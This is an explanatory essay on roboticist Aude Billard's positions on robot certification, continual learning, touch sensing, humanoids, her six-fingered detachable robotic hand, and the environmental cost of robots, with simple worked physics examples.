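Although Billard wants safety guarantees, she spoke in a 2019 ICRA panel debate against the motion that robotics needs a level of regulation and certification similar to that of fields such as aviation, even if this slows innovation. Melonee Wise also spoke against the motion, and James Mickens and Ludovic Righetti spoke for it, according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2019).

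Her side argued that robots are inherently hard to certify because their behaviour can change over time and often depends on unpredictable people. The roadmap instead gives much the same difficulties as a reason to build robots that regulators can assess.

This is weak evidence that she changed her mind. Wang, Tang and colleagues, who organized this series of debates, write in *The future of robotics research* that some speakers defended positions they did not hold. The magazine reports the arguments by side, without saying which were Billard's, and adds that the panel broadly agreed that some regulation is ultimately necessary. Opposing aviation-style certification is also consistent with wanting engineers to prove what they can about their robots.

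### Robots that keep learning

In the roadmap, Billard and colleagues set a long-term goal of robots that keep learning throughout their working lives, because no initial data set could prepare them for everything they will meet. This would make any approval harder to maintain. They suggest running the learning alongside a control module that uses only skills engineers have already validated. They leave open how to test a robot when nobody knows what it will encounter or learn, how to choose what it may forget, and how to make sure a new skill hasn't displaced an important old one.

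The 2011 method offers a small part of an answer. It could not learn continuously, so adding demonstrations meant either retraining from the beginning or merging a second learned motion into the first. Merging preserves the guarantee if both motions have the same target, because every matrix still meets the condition. A robot can therefore learn another motion and still be guaranteed to reach the saucer, but the guarantee doesn't cover grip force, so the robot could lose what it had learned about how hard to hold the cup.

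Statistical evidence has a similar problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's record is hard to interpret because the company keeps changing its cars and software. Waymo can at least test an update before sending it to the fleet. If each household robot learned in its own kitchen, there would soon be thousands of versions to assess.

Robots' bodies change as well. After five or eight years a robot may need a new gripper or motor, and according to the roadmap, engineers lack good algorithms for transferring its skills automatically, even when the change is small. The robot would have to work out which knowledge still applies, how to fill the gaps, and when to start again. There has been some progress. In one project cited in the roadmap, training on pooled data from many kinds of robot worked better for a given task than training on data for that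 task alone.

Despite these problems, Billard and her co-authors describe large-scale deployment as "possibly foreseeable in the next decade". They are more positive about simulators than she and Kragic were in 2019. They write that simulators can now reproduce walking on rough ground and the handling of realistic household objects, though contact forces and soft surfaces still cause trouble. They add that robots will not spread widely if each new job takes a team of experts weeks of data collection, so people who are not roboticists must be able to teach them with a few instructions and demonstrations. But on the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, real robots still failed more often than they succeeded after ten demonstrations of each new task.

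## Hands, touch and humanoids

*In good hands* (2024), a column Billard wrote alone for *Science* five months before the Atlanta debate, disputes the belief that robots need only data and AI to handle objects skilfully. She expected better control software to keep widening the range of tasks robots can do, but argued that "AI, data, and control theory alone are not enough" because a brain also needs a body, and particularly hands, suited to the task. Her argument applies to her own speciality, control theory, as well as to AI.

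Her examples are a package that starts to slip and a knife about to cut into the table. In both cases the robot has milliseconds to prevent damage it cannot undo.

Suppose a robot is chopping a carrot, and the knife is moving down at 30 cm per second when it is one millimetre above the table. To stop in time, it has to slow down at a rate of

a = v² ÷ 2d = 0.3² ÷ (2 × 0.001) = 45 m/s²

which is more than four times the acceleration of gravity. The whole stop takes less than seven milliseconds. If the knife, hand and forearm together act like a mass of 2 kg, the motors have to produce a net upward force of 90 newtons. A network could recognize the right moment perfectly, and an engineer could prove that 90 newtons would stop the blade, but motors that can manage only 50 would still let it hit the table. If the moving parts weighed half a kilogram, 23 newtons would be enough.

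Holding the package requires fast sensing as well as strength. A camera running at 30 pictures a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, and a package that has slipped completely free falls about 5 mm in that time. If the robot needs a tenth of a second to notice and respond, the package falls 5 cm.

People can't respond within a millisecond either, because nerve signals take tens of milliseconds to travel from the fingertips and back. They rely partly on skin that moulds itself to an object and holds on to it. A robot's fingertips can help in the same way. When two fingers hold an object from the sides, each has to press with a force of at least

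F = mg ÷ 2μ

where m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A one-kilogram carton needs about 12 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.4, but only 6 if a grippier coating raises μ to 0.8. The better fingertip halves the squeeze that the carton has to withstand, before anyone has trained anything.

Remote control can test this argument. If a person can fold a towel by steering a robot's grippers, then the grippers are good enough and the robot lacks only the skill. Many tasks probably pass this test. Tedrake's robot cored and sliced apples with simple grippers, presumably after a person had demonstrated the task by steering them. Billard's examples are harder for a remote operator, who would see the slip on a screen and react perhaps a fifth of a second later. Her case for better bodies is therefore much stronger for tasks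 with fast, forceful contact, like the ones she chose, than for slow ones.

### What a camera misses

Eight months later, in *Robots that share our spaces require proprioception and a sense of touch*, Billard (2025) asked readers to imagine reaching for their office light switch with their eyes closed. They might find it, or they might hit the corner of the desk or knock over a mug that a colleague had just left there. Proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are and how they move, lets them track how far their hand has reached. Touch lets them detect the mug, which is not in their memory of the room. Billard concluded that robots need both senses to work safely and successfully around people.

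Just when a robot most needs to see what it is touching, its fingers block the camera's view, and its elbow may be out of the frame altogether. A camera also doesn't measure force. A milk carton looks much the same under 6 newtons as under 9, until the cardboard buckles.

Robots already have a basic form of proprioception, since sensors in their joints measure the joint angles. Errors in these angles grow along the arm, so an error of one degree at the shoulder shifts a hand 70 cm away by 1.2 cm. Rigid industrial arms are far more accurate than that. With soft fingers or joints pulled by cables, however, material between the sensor and the fingertip can stretch or bend, so the measured angles no longer give the fingertip's exact position.

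Touch would also help with a weakness in Billard's stability guarantees. They ensure that an arm reaches the target it is given, but if a faulty camera reading puts that target in the wrong place, the arm will set the cup down beside the saucer. If its fingers could feel the cup meet the table 1 cm lower than expected, the robot could at least detect the error.

Perla Maiolino, who develops artificial skin for robots at Oxford, describes the same imbalance in *The science of human touch* (2025). She writes that robots can recognize objects and sort thousands of parcels an hour, but quickly reach their limits when they have to touch something gently.

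Physical Intelligence's robots, however, learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras. A camera can detect some forces indirectly, such as when a knife bends or the peanut butter moves, so robots can do some tasks that seem to require touch without it. But Billard's column is about robots that share space with people. A robot that sees it has pressed too hard on a slice of bread can try again with another, but it would be unacceptable for it to learn how hard to press on someone's arm this way.

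Softer robot bodies are harder to control. In 2022 Billard told Swissinfo that soft materials make a robot's behaviour "very non-linear" and its measurements uncertain. For example, when a rounded rubber fingertip presses against a flat surface, the force grows roughly with the depth to the power of 1.5, so pressing twice as deep takes about 2.8 times the force. Real fingers have irregular shapes and layers, which make the relationship more complicated. Billard said that controlling soft materials would require new algorithms, including AI, and she expected roboticists to succeed. The soft hands she wants are among the hardest things to describe with the explicit models she also wants, so they are a good place to use learning.

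### What she has said about humanoids

A robot that works around people does not have to look human. Billard, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, mention vacuum cleaners, drones and prostheses as robots that already operate close to people. They argue that developers can no longer count on users being trained factory staff, so programming robots now requires a deep understanding of the social, ethical and cultural rules of the places where people live. They want a research programme over the next two decades to produce robots that can interact helpfully with people in any environment. This is another joint statement, with ten co-authors, and what it calls for applies to robots of every shape.

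Billard (2025) opened her president's message of September 2025, *Humanoids and Robot Learning*, by asking why the society's conference on humanoids was about to meet jointly with the Conference on Robot Learning for the first time. The humanoids conference took place in Seoul from 30 September to 2 October, according to IEEE RAS's *RAS Events at Humanoids 2025*, with a joint programme for the two communities. Billard had ties to both, having chaired the learning conference in 2018. Holding a conference on humanoids does not commit the society or its president to endorsing the machines that companies sell.

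Billard was already speaking about humanoids in December 2010, when she and Dan Grollman gave a talk in Nashville at an event called "Humanoids: What's next?". In their slides, *Teaching motor skills from humans to humanoids* (Billard and Grollman, 2010), they describe learning from demonstration as a method that people claim is natural because it resembles how humans teach each other. They describe a humanoid as a robot that can learn as a human does.

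In April 2023 the Swiss public broadcaster RTS had her on its programme *Forum* to discuss a different worry, how far robots will go to replace people. The summary in the Avis d'expert‧e‧s archive entry, *How far will robots go to replace us?* (2023), covers ChatGPT and other programs that might take over some of people's work, but not legged robots.

None of this amounts to a verdict for or against humanoids. Billard has been much blunter about the human hand.

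### A hand that walks away from its arm

"The fantastic human hand is not that fantastic," Billard told the journalist Ari Daniel (2026). As a mother of three, she constantly carries things in her fingers and under her arms, and she had noticed how awkwardly people have to twist to grab something behind them. She had dreamed for years of designing a hand that "departs from anthropomorphic hands", she said in an interview quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *This Detachable Robotic Hand Can Scurry Around and Grasp Objects*.

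The hand that she and her colleagues presented in *Nature Communications* in January 2026 has up to six identical fingers with silicone tips. EPFL's *Reversible, detachable robotic hand redefines dexterity* explains that the palm and the back are interchangeable, and that any fingers can pair up to pinch an object as a thumb and finger do. A human thumb can pair with four fingers. If any two of n fingers can pair up, there are

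n(n - 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs, which makes 10 for five fingers and 15 for six. The hand can also let go of its arm, crawl off on its fingers like a spider and carry objects back under its palm or on top.

The team used a machine-learning algorithm to search for the best design, then built the hand from silicone, electric motors and 3D-printed parts, according to Smithsonian magazine.

In one test, the hand held a mustard bottle on one side while its free fingers bent backwards to pick up a can of crisps on the other. Billard and Kragic's 2019 review had illustrated the limits of robots with a picture of one holding two objects that a person had put in its hand. Euronews (2026) reported that the new hand also fetched up to three objects in a row before reattaching itself, and that it can reproduce more than 30 common human grasps and lift up to 2 kg. With more than five fingers, it can unscrew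 the cap of a large bottle or drive a screw into wood with a screwdriver, jobs that usually take a person two hands.

Billard told EPFL that there was no real limit on how many objects the hand could hold: "we simply add more fingers". Her own results suggest there is a limit, since the hand takes at most six fingers and the team found that four or five gave the best balance.

Matei Ciocarlie, a mechanical engineer at Columbia University who did not work on the hand, praised it as an example of what designers can achieve once they stop worrying about human constraints. Nancy Pollard of Carnegie Mellon University, who was also not involved, said that a finger that bends both ways may not press as hard as a human one, and that she saw little evidence of the fingers manipulating an object once they held it.

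Pollard's second objection matters a good deal here. Picking up a can with the back of the hand demonstrates reach, while Billard's 2024 column was about adjusting to changes during contact, as when a package slips. A hand that excels at reaching can still be poor at adjusting. The 2026 hand is good evidence that human anatomy is not the best design for every job, but weaker evidence about which design would give robots the dexterity Billard found missing.

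### The case for the human form

People have built stairs, door handles and scissors to suit their own bodies. A robot of roughly the same shape can use them as they are, while any other robot may need its own tools or a converted building. This is a strong argument for humanoids for a company that wants to sell one machine for thousands of jobs.

The argument is stronger for a robot's overall size and reach than for its anatomical details. Billard's robotic hand can hold and turn a screwdriver without a thumb. If it can reproduce most human grasps, it can presumably hold most handles, though Pollard's doubt about finger pressure would apply to stiff scissors. Wheelchairs and delivery trolleys already get around many buildings, so wheels would be enough for a robot there, but not in buildings where it has to use stairs.

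The human form also makes it easier to learn from people. When a teacher in a sensor glove bends an index finger by 40 degrees, a program can send nearly the same angle to the index finger of a human-like robot hand. The program still has to get the force right, since motors and rubber differ from muscles and skin, but the angle is a sensible starting point. If the robot hand has six identical fingers, someone first has to decide which one counts as the index finger. Nobody can demonstrate how to pick up a can with the back of the hand, because no person can do it.

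This is awkward for a researcher who has spent her career teaching robots by example. One option is to guide the robot itself through the motion. Billard and Grollman pointed out in 2010 that this works with any type of robot. It is practical for an arm, but a teacher with two hands would struggle to guide six fingers at once. The other option is to let the hand practise in simulation, but it would then depend on how the simulator models contact and friction, and Billard and her co-authors still see problems there.

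The value of the human form therefore depends partly on who is right about how much data robots need. If robots will learn mainly from huge numbers of recordings of people, including YouTube videos, a body that can copy those people directly is very valuable. If a few well-chosen examples and a good explicit model are enough, engineers can choose a less human body and collect examples specifically for it. Billard's preference for unusual hands is consistent with her doubts about scaling.

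The factory results from 2026 do not show whether the humanoid shape is an advantage, because no robot of another shape did the same job as the humanoid on the Mercedes-Benz lines.

### Whether a robot is worth having

In the 2022 interview, Billard, who was then also a Lausanne city councillor for the Social Democrats, questioned whether some robots should exist. "Let's be honest – I don't really believe in sustainable robots," she told Swissinfo. She proposed saving energy by using robots only when necessary. She compared them to cars, which society will always need for firefighters and ambulances, though it should still ask what burden cars place on everyone else.

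She gave two examples of how to choose, both of which depend on what the robot offers that the alternative doesn't. One can question using a robot dog when real dogs exist. An automated wheelchair uses more energy than a mechanical one, but she thought society would prefer it because it gives the user more mobility, independence and quality of life.

Household humanoids could do poorly on this test. One that drew 300 watts for eight hours a day would use almost 900 kilowatt-hours a year, several times as much as a modern refrigerator, and a robot on legs needs some of that power just to stay upright. That energy use might be easy to justify for someone who cannot lift a pan or pick up a dropped key. It is harder to justify for an owner who could easily do the chores, unless the time saved is worth a lot to them. Billard's crawling hand would do better on the test in the jobs her colleague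 Xiao Gao has in mind for it, such as retrieving objects from a water pipe or a submarine's engine room, where a person may not fit.

Three years later, Billard (2025) returned to the subject in *Science* with *Designing and using robots for environmental sustainability*. She began by writing that a passer-by asked what robots are made of and what powers them would say metal and electricity, while an expert would list circuit boards, laser scanners, cameras, electronic skins, batteries and hydraulic pumps. Her subject now included how robots might help the environment, as well as how they harm it. She need not have changed her mind, since a robot that cleans a river can do enough good to justify its environmental footprint, even if the robot itself is not sustainable.

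Her professional society, IEEE RAS, now makes a similar distinction. Its *How Green Is Your Robot?* lists robots that clean rivers, sort waste and monitor ecosystems, but notes that even the greenest robot has an environmental impact, from the mining of rare earths to its disposal. Bram Vanderborght of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel leads a project that gives roboticists an online tool for estimating this impact, component by component. The roboticist Mirko Kovač, whom the Swiss government quotes on its website, is more hopeful than Billard was in 2022. He wants "symbiotic" robots that go beyond using resources efficiently and help to regenerate the environment.

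A tool like Vanderborght's could quantify the footprints in Billard's comparison. The automated wheelchair would probably have a larger footprint than the robot dog, because it is heavier and carries a person all day. Billard would still choose the wheelchair, because she also considers what a machine does for its user.
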